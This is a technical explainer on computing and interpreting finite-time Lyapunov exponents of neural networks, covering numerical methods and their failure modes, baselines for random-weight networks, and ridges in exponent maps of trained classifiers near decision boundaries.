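*Lyapunov Exponents without Rescaling and Reorthogonalization* explains that rescaling counters the exponential growth of the vectors, while re-orthogonalization counters their collapse onto the direction of fastest growth. The standard method, due to Shimada and Nagashima and to Benettin and colleagues, is decades old and still used for chaotic systems, for instance in *Degree-of-freedom and optimization-dynamic effects on the observability of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky systems* (2025). *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (2008) points out that this method is in practice a QR decomposition, although the original papers do not use the term.

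For layers of width N, applying one layer to k vectors takes about N²k multiplications, and the decomposition takes about 2Nk². *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* identifies the decomposition as the slowest step. Computing the exponents over ten input sequences of 100 steps took about 4% of the time needed to train the network. Decomposing only every tenth step makes the calculation nearly ten times as fast, but rounding errors then build up and the lowest exponents flatten into a false plateau. The paper also suggests a warm-up, in which the state and the vectors settle before measurement starts. This makes sense for a long recurrent run, but in a feedforward classifier it would leave the first layers out of the measurement.

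At finite depth, the diagonal of R does not give the singular values, which is a more serious difference from the recurrent case. The product of the first diagonal entries is |Jq₁|, the growth of the starting vector q₁ in the first column. At the input (1, 0) of the two-layer example, starting from the coordinate axes gives a first exponent of −1.89, while the true maximum is −0.693. With a random start in 784 dimensions, the shortfall can typically reach 0.21 for 16 layers.

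*Derivatives and Constraints in Chaotic Flows* calls the QR method an approximate version of the singular value method. Most users omit the correction to this approximation because they want infinite-time exponents, but that paper includes it because it deals with shorter times. *The statistical geometry of material loops in turbulence* (2021) treats the QR rates as an alternative definition of finite-time exponents, one that depends on the coordinate system. Only the sum of the rates is always reliable. If every layer has the same width and k equals that width, the sum is (1/L) ln |det J| for any starting basis.

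The exact values can still be computed by repeatedly carrying the final Q back through the transposed layer matrices and then forward again, with a decomposition after each matrix. Each round trip applies JᵀJ to the whole set of vectors, just as a step of power iteration does to a single vector, and the totals converge to the logarithms of the singular values.

Other methods also protect the product from numerical error. *Lagrangian study of transport and mixing in a mesoscale eddy street* (2012) splits a long time interval into short ones and multiplies their matrices using extra digits. Fernando and Guitchounts build the product through repeated singular value decompositions, keeping the 512 largest singular values each time. This precaution was justified because the largest singular value of a single block was in places about a million times the smallest.

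| Method | What it returns | Derivative passes per input | Main matrix in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian | All exponents and directions | One per output or one per input coordinate, whichever is fewer | m × n |
| Power iteration | λ₁ and the stretching direction | Two per step | None, only single vectors |
| QR, one sweep | Approximations to k exponents | k, plus one decomposition per layer | N × k |

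### Checking the result

The easiest way to test the code is to run it on a network whose exponents are known. For the two-layer example, it should reproduce the four exponents in that example's table. If power iteration gives odd results, a second test is to compare u·(Jv) with (Jᵀu)·v for random vectors u and v. If the two numbers differ by more than rounding error, the forward and backward products belong to different functions.

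Cutting a large model into blocks introduces another risk, because a block called on its own may lack something that the full model passes to it. Farid therefore chained the separate blocks and compared the result with the hidden states of the intact model. The two matched exactly for every saved version of the models.

A finite-difference check needs no derivatives at all. Run the network at x + εv and x − εv, where v is the stretching direction, and compare

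|f(x + εv) − f(x − εv)| / (2ε)

with Λ₁. Kuehn and Wöhrer write the exponent as the limit of a one-sided version of this quotient. The two-sided version is more accurate, since its error shrinks with ε² instead of ε.

The difficulty is choosing the step size ε. At the origin of the two-layer example, the true value of Λ₁ is 4, but a step of 0.5 gives an estimate of 1.82, a step of 0.1 gives 3.75 and a step of 0.01 gives 3.997. The larger steps give low estimates because they reach into the region where the neurons saturate.

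Very small steps also fail, because of rounding. At (0.5, 0) the correct ratio is 0.291 and the first output is 0.909, where single-precision numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. With ε = 10⁻⁷ the output changes by about one spacing, so the computed ratio can be 0, 0.3 or 0.6. With ε = 10⁻⁸ both inputs round to 0.5, so the computed ratio is 0 and the exponent is minus infinity.

For inputs and outputs of order 1, the best step is roughly the cube root of the relative precision, which is 0.004 in single precision and 5 × 10⁻⁶ in double. It is safer to try every power of ten from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸ and look for a range where the ratio stays constant. Random directions are a useful extra check because, in that range, none of them should give an exponent above Λ₁.

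### Choices that change the number

Changing the units of the input shifts every exponent. Vock and Meisel map pixels to the range from −1 to 1, and an equivalent nine-layer network with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 would have exponents 0.077 higher.

Standardizing each input feature by its own standard deviation has a larger effect. It replaces J by JS, where S is the diagonal matrix of those standard deviations. This can change the stretching direction and the ranking of inputs from most to least sensitive.

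The divisor is also a convention. Kuehn and Wöhrer divide by elapsed time because their networks are continuous in depth. One of these networks runs for 10 time units, split into 100 numerical steps, and uses five sets of weights in succession. If a perturbation grows hundredfold across that network, its exponent is 0.46 per unit of time, 0.046 per step, or 0.92 per set of weights.

Residual networks raise a similar question, because a transformer block contains two sublayers, and dividing by sublayers halves the exponent. It also matters whether the logarithm comes from the whole stack or from each block separately. The average of the separate blocks' exponents is never below the exponent of the stack, because it ignores misalignment between blocks. Farid reports both, and for single blocks subtracts the growth of the hidden state:

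ln σ − ln( |state after the block| / |state before it| ),

where σ is the largest singular value of the block's Jacobian. A block that simply doubles its input has ln σ = 0.693 but a relative exponent of 0.

Storm and colleagues plot Lλ₁, the logarithm of the total growth, in their maps for two-dimensional inputs, but λ₁ in their map for handwritten digits. Comparing the colours requires multiplying the digit values by 16, the depth of that network. Lλ₁ is better for comparing the sensitivity of networks with different depths, or of one network at different endpoints, because it does not depend on how layers are counted.

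Averaging the exponents over inputs gives a different result from averaging the expansions first and then taking the logarithm. Suppose that over ten layers one input has an expansion factor of 100 and another has a factor of 0.01. The average of their exponents is 0, while the logarithm of their average expansion, divided by ten, is 0.39. A single very sensitive input can dominate the average expansion, but it has much less influence on the average exponent.

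A Jacobian averaged over inputs gives the mean response to one fixed perturbation, and its largest singular value does not measure the typical sensitivity of an input. For example, two inputs with Jacobians J and −J are equally sensitive, but their average Jacobian is zero. Fernando and Guitchounts compute singular values separately for each input, but compute eigenvalues from a Jacobian averaged over 1,000 inputs.

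### Failures and their symptoms

Minus infinity at confidently classified inputs usually points to the probability endpoint. For a two-class network with a sigmoid output, the Jacobian of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the Jacobian of the logit. Panahi and colleagues work this out for two Gaussian classes. At distance r from the decision boundary, the expansion is

(α/4) sech²(αr/2),

where α is the distance between the class means divided by their common variance. Far from the boundary it falls off like αe^(−α|r|), which is tiny but never zero.

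In single precision, p rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17, so a program that evaluates p(1 − p) gets a slope of 0 and an exponent of minus infinity. At a logit of −17, p is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which single precision can represent, so the exponent stays finite. A map that shows minus infinity on only one side of the boundary is therefore a strong hint of this rounding error.

With several classes, the slope matrix is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which keeps the small probabilities. In single precision it fails only when the leading logit is about 100 above all the others, but in half precision a gap of about 17 is enough. The simplest fix is to end the computation at the logits, although the choice of endpoint also affects whether ridges appear. With two classes, one can instead add ln p and ln(1 − p) to the logarithm of the logit's expansion, using a function that computes both without first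 rounding p. Dropping infinite values from an average does not solve the problem, because the remaining inputs are mainly those about which the network is undecided.

An exponent of minus infinity can be correct. If all the ReLU neurons in one layer are inactive, small input changes have no effect on the endpoint. An all-black image in a ReLU network without thresholds is a borderline case. Every neuron sits exactly at its kink, where software conventionally sets the slope to 0, so the program returns a zero Jacobian even if the network would respond to a slightly brighter image. Kinks also disturb the finite-difference check. If x + εv and x − εv lie on different linear patches, the quotient mixes their slopes, and it stops changing with ε only when ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest kink. Typically, the check agrees well at most inputs and clearly fails at a few.

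Dropout switches off random neurons during training. If it stays on while the exponents are computed, repeated calculations at the same input give different results and power iteration does not converge. The finite-difference ratio also grows tenfold whenever ε shrinks tenfold, because the difference between the outputs of two random subnetworks does not shrink with ε.

In training mode, batch normalization rescales neuron values using the mean and variance of the current batch, so an image's exponent depends on which other images are in its batch. Running the network in this mode also updates the stored averages, which changes the network being measured. Evaluation mode prevents both problems.

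Stalled power iteration is hard to notice because its output looks reasonable. The growth hardly changes from step to step, but the direction keeps drifting, and two random starts end in different directions. This usually happens when the leading singular values are close together. Farid found the same weakness with the matrix of second derivatives of a training loss. Power iteration, started each time from the previous result, gave a largest eigenvalue 2% to 7% above a stability threshold. The Lanczos method, which combines the vectors from all its steps instead of keeping only the latest, gave one 5% to 14% above. An error of a few per cent in Λ₁ barely affects the exponent of a deep network, but supporting a claim about the stretching direction requires the Lanczos method or iterating several vectors at once.

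### What to report

Another person can reproduce an exponent if the report states:

- the endpoint, including whether the last activation function belongs to it;
- the units and preprocessing of the inputs, and the norm if it is not Euclidean;
- the divisor, the base of the logarithm, and whether the number is λ₁ or Lλ₁;
- which inputs went in and how many, what was averaged, and the spread of the individual values;
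- the algorithm and numerical precision, with the number of iterations or the stopping rule;
- the state of dropout and batch normalization, and the result of at least one independent check.

Published papers often omit details that affect the values of the exponents. Vock and Meisel give the pixel range and define L as the number of hidden layers, but do not make clear whether their "input-output Jacobian" ends at the last hidden layer or at the logits. If it ends at the logits, it spans ten layers instead of nine, and dividing by ten would make every exponent 10% smaller. Storm and colleagues name the endpoint and the depth, but do not give the pixel range for their digit network. A scale of 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 would raise the network's exponents by 0.35, so without the range, these exponents can be compared with one another but not with those of a different network.

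## What to expect from a network with random weights

A network has finite-time exponents even before training, when its weights are random. These exponents are the baseline for comparison with a trained network. The trained network's exponents are evidence about learning only if random weights in the same architecture would rarely produce them. When the weights are independent Gaussians, one can calculate much of this baseline by hand.

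### The growth rate in a wide network

Suppose that every weight has mean zero and variance σ², every threshold is zero, and every layer has N neurons. A small perturbation δ of one layer's values changes the weighted input of neuron i in the next layer by the sum of w_ij δ_j over all j. This sum is Gaussian with variance σ²|δ|², and the neuron's slope g′(b_i) multiplies it. Adding up the squares over all N neurons gives

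|δ′|² ≈ GNσ² |δ|²,

where G is the average of g′(b)² over the layer. The approximation improves with width, because the sum over neurons then stays close to its average. It also requires the slopes to be independent of the changes they multiply. This holds if δ is perpendicular to the list of values it perturbs, and in a wide layer a random δ nearly is.

After L layers the squared length has changed by a factor of (GNσ²)^L. The length itself has changed by the square root of that, so the rate per layer is

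½ ln(GNσ²).

In the preprint of their paper, Storm and colleagues write this rate as ln(GNσ²), without the ½. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025) includes it, and its simulations of wide networks agree with the halved value. The error doubles the rate but does not change where it is zero. Storm and colleagues start training with ln(GNσ²) at −0.2 or 0.2, for which the predicted rates are −0.1 and 0.1.

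The rate is zero if GNσ² = 1, which is the critical choice of initial weights. A linear network has G = 1, so its critical variance is 1/N. For ReLU, half the neurons have slope 1 and half have slope 0, so G = ½ and the critical variance is 2/N. (Many papers write σ_w² for the product Nσ², so their critical values are 1 and 2.)

For tanh, G is 1 for very small signals and falls as the neurons saturate. With zero thresholds and Nσ² = 1.1, the signals grow until the weighted inputs have a variance of about 0.05. This lowers G to 0.91 and leaves a rate of only about 0.001, compared with ½ ln 1.1, or 0.048, if G stayed at 1. Exactly at Nσ² = 1, the signals slowly die out. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, give the variance after ℓ layers as about 1/(2ℓ), and perturbations shrink at the same pace as the signals, roughly as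 1/√ℓ. This is much slower than exponential decay, but it still makes the exponent of a 16-layer network slightly negative.

In a wide network, the rate is the same for every input once the signals have settled, so a map of it would be flat. Storm and colleagues find that the ridges in the maps of trained networks also fade as the width increases.

### Ordered and chaotic phases

The sign of the rate also determines what happens to pairs of inputs. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues tracked the correlation between the hidden values of two inputs in wide tanh networks with random thresholds. If GNσ² is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where the hidden values of any two inputs become more alike from layer to layer until they are almost the same in the deepest layers. If it is above 1, the network is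 in the chaotic phase, where the hidden values of even two nearly identical inputs drift apart. Because tanh is bounded, these values cannot separate without limit, and their correlation settles below 1. In networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the size of the signals typically settled within about 4 layers, but the correlations took about 20. Poole and colleagues call the chaos transient because the process stops at the last layer.

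Random thresholds move the boundary between the phases. For tanh networks whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.3, Tamai and colleagues put the critical point at Nσ² ≈ 1.95, nearly twice the value for zero thresholds. The thresholds push neurons away from the steepest part of tanh, which lowers G to about 0.51, so the network needs larger weights to reach the critical point.

The phases matter for training because gradients pass back through the same matrices. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer et al., 2016) measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, where they vanished exponentially in the ordered phase and exploded exponentially in the chaotic phase. The paper also defines a depth scale, the number of layers over which the difference between the correlation of two inputs and its final value shrinks by a factor of e. In the ordered phase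 this scale is 1/|ln(GNσ²)|, and it becomes infinite at the critical point.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Training worked up to a depth of about six depth scales. In the ordered phase, this means that L times the rate must not fall below about −3, where a perturbation has shrunk to 5% of its original length. A network with a rate of −0.05 should therefore be trainable up to about 60 layers. The rule is empirical, and Schoenholz and colleagues do not explain the factor of six.

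A deep network can fail to train even when the rate is near zero. When Schoenholz and colleagues dropped 1% of neurons at random, the trainable depth fell to about 100 layers, even near the point where gradients neither grow nor shrink. The random removals decorrelate two copies of the same input, and no choice of weight variance prevents this.

Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) tested the connection with the exponent directly in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*. In networks with 20 layers of 500 neurons, they randomly assigned each neuron either tanh or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU given by z/(1 + e^(−z)). They chose the weight variance so that GNσ² = 1 for vanishingly small signals, whatever the mixture. At realistic signal sizes, the growth rate was negative below a Swish fraction of about 0.83 and positive above it. At the same fraction,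 the variance of the signals stopped changing with depth.

The phase changed with the mixture because G depends on the average squared slope, which falls for tanh as signals grow but at first rises for Swish. For very small signals, the calculated transition is at a fraction of 0.91. Lesser and Chowdhury attribute the difference to their inputs, whose variance was 1, and found that smaller inputs moved the transition towards 0.91. Checking whether a network is critical therefore requires measuring G at the signal sizes that its real inputs produce. The rate they measured is also not exactly the maximal exponent λ₁, because they followed random perturbations and discarded the first five layers.

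### Fluctuations at finite width

In a narrow network, the growth factor of each layer varies from one random draw of the weights to another. A linear network shows this most clearly because its statistics can be calculated exactly. For a fixed input direction u of length 1 and weights of variance 1/N, each layer multiplies the squared length by a sum of N squared standard Gaussian numbers, divided by N. The sum follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. The next layer's weights are independent of the direction in which the perturbation now points, so the factors of different layers are independent. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, write the total as

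ln |Ju|² = Σ ln(χ²_N / N),

with one independent chi-squared variable for each of the L layers.

Each term has a mean of about −1/N and a variance of about 2/N. The log-length ln |Ju| is half the sum of these terms, so its mean is about −L/(2N) and its variance about L/(2N). For N = 20 and L = 16, the exact mean is −0.41 and the exact standard deviation is 0.65. A typical perturbation shrinks to about two thirds of its length, but one that shrinks to a third or grows by a quarter is still within about one standard deviation of the mean. The mean rate per layer is −0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.041.

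The mean is negative even though these weights are critical. Most draws shrink the perturbation, but a few with large growth bring the average of |Ju|² over all draws to exactly 1. The logarithm gives those few draws less weight, so its mean falls below zero. The effect is smaller in wider networks. For nine layers of 1,000 neurons, as in one of the classifiers of Vock and Meisel, the standard deviation of the total log-length would be only 0.07.

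For ReLU, the slope matrices depend on earlier weights, which Hanin and Nica handle with a symmetry argument. Flipping the signs of a neuron's threshold and all its incoming weights switches the neuron between active and inactive, but leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged. At any one input, the singular values therefore have the same distribution as if an independent coin toss had decided whether each neuron was active. These coin tosses raise the variance of ln |Ju|² from about 2L/N to about 5L/N. In a critical ReLU network with N = 20 and L = 16, ln |Ju| therefore has a mean of about −1 and a standard deviation of about 1.

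Tanh has the opposite effect, because saturation damps unusually large signals. In the lectures of Bahri and colleagues, a measure of how much the signals fluctuate between draws grows as 5ℓ/N for critical ReLU networks but only as 2ℓ/(3N) for tanh. In very narrow tanh networks, the chaotic phase can disappear. Tamai and colleagues followed perturbations through 100,000 layers and found that the exponent at small widths was negative for every weight variance they tried, but at a width of 50 it was already close to the infinite-width prediction.

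In a linear network the Jacobian is the same at every input, so all of this variation comes from the draw of the weights. A single random network is therefore a poor baseline, even if one averages its exponents over thousands of inputs.

### Why the largest exponent exceeds the typical rate

The results so far describe the growth of a perturbation in an arbitrary direction, whereas the maximal exponent describes growth in the most favourable one. The two are related by

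|Ju|² = Σ Λᵢ² cᵢ²,

where cᵢ is the component of u along the i-th right singular vector. For a random u in N dimensions, each cᵢ² averages 1/N, so |Ju| measures roughly the root mean square of the singular values. Λ₁ is their maximum, and the more unequal they are, the further it lies above the typical growth.

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculate the entire distribution of singular values for networks of infinite width. For a product of L critical Gaussian matrices, the largest squared singular value is

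Λ₁² = (L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L.

For a single layer, the formula gives Λ₁² = 4, which agrees with the known maximum singular value of 2 for a large Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1/N. For many layers, Λ₁² approaches eL, where e ≈ 2.718, so Λ₁ grows like √(eL). Pennington and colleagues write that the largest singular value grows linearly with depth, but their formula gives linear growth for its square.

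With L = 16, the formula gives Λ₁ ≈ 6.7 and λ₁ = ln(6.7)/16 ≈ 0.12. A critical network, in which a random perturbation neither grows nor shrinks on average, therefore has a clearly positive maximal exponent. For critical ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, Λ₁² is approximately 2eL, which gives Λ₁ ≈ 9.3 and λ₁ ≈ 0.14 at the same depth. So a positive value of this size in a trained 16-layer network is not evidence of instability or chaos.

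The infinite-width formula gives a somewhat high value for narrow linear networks. Since |Ju| is at least Λ₁|c₁|, the average of ln Λ₁ can exceed the average of ln |Ju| by at most the average of ln(1/|c₁|), which is 2.11 in 20 dimensions. For N = 20 and L = 16, the average of ln |Ju| is −0.41, so the average of ln Λ₁ is at most −0.41 + 2.11 = 1.70, and the average λ₁ is at most 0.106.

These figures assume as many inputs as neurons. If 784 pixels feed a first layer of 20 neurons whose weights also have variance 1/20, that layer's 20 nonzero singular values are all close to √(784/20), or 6.3. This raises λ₁ by about 0.1 in a 16-layer linear network, but a random pixel change grows no more than before, because most of it lies in directions that have no effect on the first layer. Using a variance of 1/784 in the first layer largely removes the increase in λ₁. A fair baseline is therefore the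 exponents of many randomly drawn networks with the trained network's input size, layer widths and initialization rule, computed at the same inputs.

### Depth first or width first

The infinite-width formulas let the width go to infinity at a fixed depth, while the multiplicative ergodic theorem lets the depth go to infinity at a fixed width. For critical Gaussian weights, the order of the limits changes the result. If the width goes to infinity first, the log-length of a fixed direction stays at 0 at any depth, and Λ₁ grows without limit as √(eL). If the width is fixed, each layer adds about −1/(2N) to the log-length on average, so the log-length goes to minus infinity with depth, and eventually even Λ₁ shrinks towards zero. Hanin and Nica use this example to show that the limits cannot be exchanged, although they print plus infinity instead of minus infinity for the fixed-width limit.

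| Depth L | λ₁ at infinite width | Upper limit on the average λ₁ at N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.119 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.028 | −0.004 |
| 200 | 0.016 | −0.015 |

The table compares the two cases for linear networks with critical weights and as many inputs as neurons. At 100 layers, the infinite-width formula predicts that the most sensitive direction grows 16.5-fold, while the average log-growth at a width of 20 is already negative. Which description to use depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/N. This ratio is 0.8 for the digit network of Storm and colleagues, which has 16 layers of 20 neurons, so neither limit is accurate there. Hanin and Nica show that if depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio, ln |Ju|² approaches a normal distribution with variance β and mean −β/2, where β is 2L/N for linear networks and 5L/N for ReLU.

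The spectrum as a whole is less sensitive to the order. Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, prove that if both depth and width are large, the numbers Λᵢ^(2/L) of a critical linear network spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the relative rate at which the two grow. The weights need not be Gaussian. The fraction of exponents below a negative value t is therefore e^(2t). Half of them lie below −0.35, so even in a critical network half of the singular directions shrink by about 30% or more per layer. The ratio of depth to width still affects the fine detail, including the fluctuations of the largest exponent.

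### Orthogonal weights

Independent Gaussian weights keep the average squared singular value of a critical network at 1, but the singular values spread further apart with every layer. Orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect, prevent this spread in a linear network. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so every singular value is 1 and every exponent is 0, at any depth and width. The order of limits therefore doesn't matter, and there are no L/N fluctuations. A network in which all singular values stay close to 1, and not just their average, is said to have dynamical isometry.

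The activation function can prevent isometry even when the weights are orthogonal. Pennington and colleagues find that critical ReLU networks cannot achieve it, because half of the neurons in each layer are inactive and the weights must be larger to compensate. At 16 layers their formula gives Λ₁ ≈ 6.5, compared with 9.3 for Gaussian weights. A hard tanh, which passes values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest, comes much closer to isometry with orthogonal weights, because smaller signals leave more neurons unclipped. If a fraction 1 − 1/L of the neurons is unclipped, Λ₁ stays below 2 at large depths. For 16 layers, Λ₁ is 1.7 and λ₁ is 0.03.

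To see whether isometry helps training, Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons to classify small colour photographs. All the networks started at the critical point, so their average squared singular values were the same. Orthogonal tanh networks with Nσ² = 1.05, which came closest to isometry, learned orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks with all four training algorithms they tried. Training speed therefore depends on much more than a network's average growth rate at the start.

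However, tanh networks learned fastest and classified new images most accurately when their initial signals were small but not vanishingly small, so perfect isometry was not the best starting point. Those networks also kept their singular values closer together later in training. All the networks were plain stacks of layers without skip connections. The results concern the best starting point for training and don't show whether good trained networks have exponents near zero.

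## Mapping the exponent over the inputs of a trained network

A wide network with random weights has nearly the same maximal exponent at every input. Training changes this. In 2021, Kondo and colleagues computed the exponents of trained multilayer classifiers and found that the classifiers were highly sensitive to small changes in inputs near a decision boundary, and less sensitive farther away. They concluded that the exponent is relatively large on the boundary, and suggested that this could help estimate how uncertain a classification is. This result compares inputs to the same network, so it does not determine the exponent's sign. Exponents of −0.1 near the boundary and −0.5 elsewhere would fit the finding as well as 0.5 and 0.1.

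Storm and colleagues (*Physical Review Letters*, 2024) mapped the exponent and the stretching directions over a plane of inputs for networks of several depths and widths. Such maps can show whether the high exponents form a ridge on the boundary and when the ridge disappears.

### Drawing the map

In Storm and colleagues' main task, each input has two coordinates, and the target is +1 on one side of a circle and −1 on the other. They used 36,000 points for training and 4,000 for testing. The networks were fully connected, with tanh neurons and a single output. The initial weights came from a Gaussian distribution with a variance proportional to 1/N, and the thresholds were set to zero. Training minimized the squared difference between output and target by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after every few examples. All the trained networks classified at least 98% of the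 points correctly.

With two inputs, the Jacobian up to the last hidden layer has N rows and only two columns, p and q, so two forward-mode passes give all of it. The Cauchy-Green tensor is then a 2 × 2 matrix with a = |p|² and c = |q|² on its diagonal and b = p·q off it, and its largest eigenvalue is

Λ₁² = (a + c)/2 + √( ((a − c)/2)² + b² ).

The stretching direction makes the angle φ = ½ atan2(2b, a − c) with the first axis. To draw the map, one evaluates both formulas at every point of a regular grid, colours each point by ln Λ₁ = Lλ₁, and marks some of the points with a short line at angle φ.

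### Ridges along the circle

In narrow, deep networks, a ridge of large positive exponents follows the circle. The exponents are much lower on both sides, so Storm and colleagues describe the two classes as basins of attraction separated by the ridge, like the two kinds of pendulum motion on either side of the separatrix. The ridge stands out more as depth increases and fades as width increases.

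The stretching directions on the ridge also change with depth. In the deepest networks they are perpendicular to the ridge, which is the condition for a repelling coherent structure in a fluid. This condition rules out shear, the known source of false ridges. One can measure the alignment by the absolute cosine of the angle between the stretching direction and the radius of the circle. This value is 1 for perfect alignment and averages 2/π (about 0.64) for random directions in a plane, so 0.7 would be weak evidence of alignment.

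The alignment arises because the target reverses when an input crosses the circular boundary but stays the same when it moves along it. Training therefore rewards sensitivity only to steps across the boundary, so this is the one direction in which a deep network still passes on perturbations strongly.

*Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* (2024) includes a similar map for a five-layer network that separates three classes in a plane, with regions of contraction in blue and expansion in orange. Ridges in such a map are more reliable than the sign of the exponent, because rescaling all the inputs by the same factor shifts the exponent equally everywhere, which can change its sign but doesn't move the ridges. Kuehn and Wöhrer found high exponents along the decision boundaries in neural differential equations too.

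### Why the ridge stops rising

Storm and colleagues found that the height of the ridge, measured as the average of Lλ₁ along the decision boundary, approached a constant C_d as depth increased, and that C_d was the same for all widths. They attribute this to the network learning to change its output by an amount of order one across the distance between neighbouring inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. The ratio of that change to that distance depends on the data and the targets, not on the number of layers.

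Training stops there because a steeper output would barely reduce the squared error. Suppose that the output near the boundary is tanh(sr), where r is the signed distance from the boundary and s is the steepness. The output is far from its targets of −1 and +1 only in a band about 2/s wide. Doubling the steepness halves the band's width and the error from the points inside it. But once the band is narrower than the gap between the nearest training points on either side, it contains hardly any points, so there is little error left to reduce.

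A rough estimate of C_d assumes that the 36,000 training points evenly fill a square of side 2. Each point then occupies a small square of area 4/36,000, with sides of about 0.0105. For the output to change by 2 over that distance, Λ₁ must be near 2/0.0105, or 190, which makes Lλ₁ about 5.2.

The true constant could easily differ from this by one or two. If the points are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is only half as large, which adds ln 2, or 0.69. The output layer lowers the constant, because the estimate covers the whole network while the exponent stops at the last hidden layer. The output neuron can multiply a change by up to the norm of its weight vector. If that norm is 5, the hidden layers need to multiply the change by only 38, and Lλ₁ falls to 3.6.

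Even the lower figure is far above the random baseline, so training produced the ridge. For 16 linear layers of 20 neurons with critical weights and two inputs, the average of ln Λ₁ is at most 0.29, by the same argument that gave 1.70 for 20 inputs.

The explanation is also easy to test. Training on a quarter of the points doubles the spacing, so C_d should fall by about 0.69.

The network could classify every point correctly with a lower ridge, for example if its output changed gradually over a tenth of the plane but had the correct sign everywhere. The output's steepness comes from fitting the targets −1 and +1 and depends on how long training continues. Storm and colleagues note that the details of the map keep changing with further training.

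The estimate also helps in choosing the grid for the map. A ridge about 0.01 wide can fall between the points of a 100 × 100 grid, which are 0.02 apart, and appear as a row of separate spots or not at all. Placing four grid points across the ridge requires about 760 points along each side of the square. This is practical for small networks, and for larger ones the finer grid is needed only around the boundary.

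### The background and the effect of width

Storm and colleagues also averaged the exponent over the centre of the input plane, away from the boundary. For sufficiently deep networks, their results suggest the relation

Lλ₁ ≈ −C_c L + ln N,

where C_c is a positive constant. Each added layer lowers the background by the same amount, while a wider network has a higher background. The results are averages over several random initializations, and each network trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, which brought the accuracy to at least 99%.

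The ridge disappears when the background reaches its height. Setting −C_c L + ln N equal to C_d gives the width at which this happens:

N_c ≈ exp(C_d + C_c L).

The crossover width grows exponentially with depth because doubling the width raises the background by only 0.69. The same two formulas give the contrast, which is the ratio of the typical expansion on the ridge to that in the background, as exp(C_d + C_c L)/N = N_c/N.

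The following table applies these formulas to networks of width 20, using C_d = 5.2 from the estimate above and C_c = 0.5 purely for illustration.

| Depth L | Lλ₁ on the ridge | Lλ₁ in the background | λ₁ on the ridge | λ₁ in the background | Crossover width N_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | −2.0 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 27,000 |
| 20 | 5.2 | −7.0 | 0.26 | −0.35 | 4 million |
| 40 | 5.2 | −17.0 | 0.13 | −0.43 | 88 billion |

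The exponent per layer on the ridge falls towards zero as the network gets deeper, even though the ridge becomes more distinct. A fixed threshold for closeness to a boundary, such as λ₁ > 0.2, would therefore detect the ridge at 20 layers but miss it at 40. In the background, λ₁ approaches −C_c, so the difference between ridge and background does not vanish, and the exponent of a trained network still depends on the input at large depth.

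The relation for the background is a fit with no derivation. Storm and colleagues compare its logarithm with the one in the growth rate of wide random networks, which their published version still gives as ln(GNσ²), without the ½. The resemblance is loose, because their initial variance is proportional to 1/N, so the width cancels out of that rate. The rate also applies to every layer, whereas the fit contains ln N only once for the whole network. The fit also cannot hold far beyond the crossover, because it would make the background rise without limit as the width increases, while at a fixed depth the largest singular value approaches a limit that is the same for all inputs.

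They add that the precise form of the crossover law may depend on the details of training. They conclude that N_c depends very strongly on depth, and the data support this conclusion better than any particular value of the constants.

### How a wide network classifies without a ridge

A network can learn the boundary even if its map is flat. If the hidden layers spread the inputs over enough dimensions, a hyperplane can separate the classes there, and only the output layer has to learn it. For a circular boundary around the origin, the single coordinate x₁² + x₂² is enough, because it is smaller for every point inside the circle than for any point outside. With the right output weights, many random neurons can approximate this coordinate without any hidden layer stretching the plane at the circle.

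Storm and colleagues tested whether this works with networks of two hidden layers. They trained only the output weights and threshold, leaving the hidden weights at their random initial values. Wide networks trained this way could classify the points, but made more errors than fully trained ones. They attribute the extra errors to chance variation in the hidden weights, which matters when the number of points exceeds twice the number of dimensions. With 36,000 training points, this holds for any width below 18,000.

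Anyone who repeats the test with a circle centred on the origin should also draw the hidden thresholds at random. If the hidden thresholds of a tanh network are zero, its hidden values at −x are exactly the negatives of those at x, because tanh(−b) = −tanh(b). The two inputs belong to the same class, but when they lie outside the circle, no choice of output weights and threshold can classify both correctly and also classify the points inside correctly.

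The study identifies the regime without ridges as lazy learning, in which the hidden weights barely change and most of the learning happens in the output layer. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define the term a little differently, calling training lazy if the network behaves throughout as though its output were a linear function of its weights, with slopes fixed at their initial values. All the weights may change, but only slightly.

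The underlying cause of laziness is the scale of the output rather than the width. Chizat and colleagues show that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α. The weights have to move only about 1/α as far to fit the targets, and over such a short distance the output is nearly linear in the weights. A network with one hidden layer adds the contributions of its m neurons and multiplies the sum by a factor α(m). Such a network becomes lazy at large width if mα(m) grows without limit. Output weights with a variance of 1/m correspond to α(m) = 1/√m, so mα(m) is √m and wide networks become lazy. With α(m) = 1/m, the hidden weights can keep learning even at infinite width.

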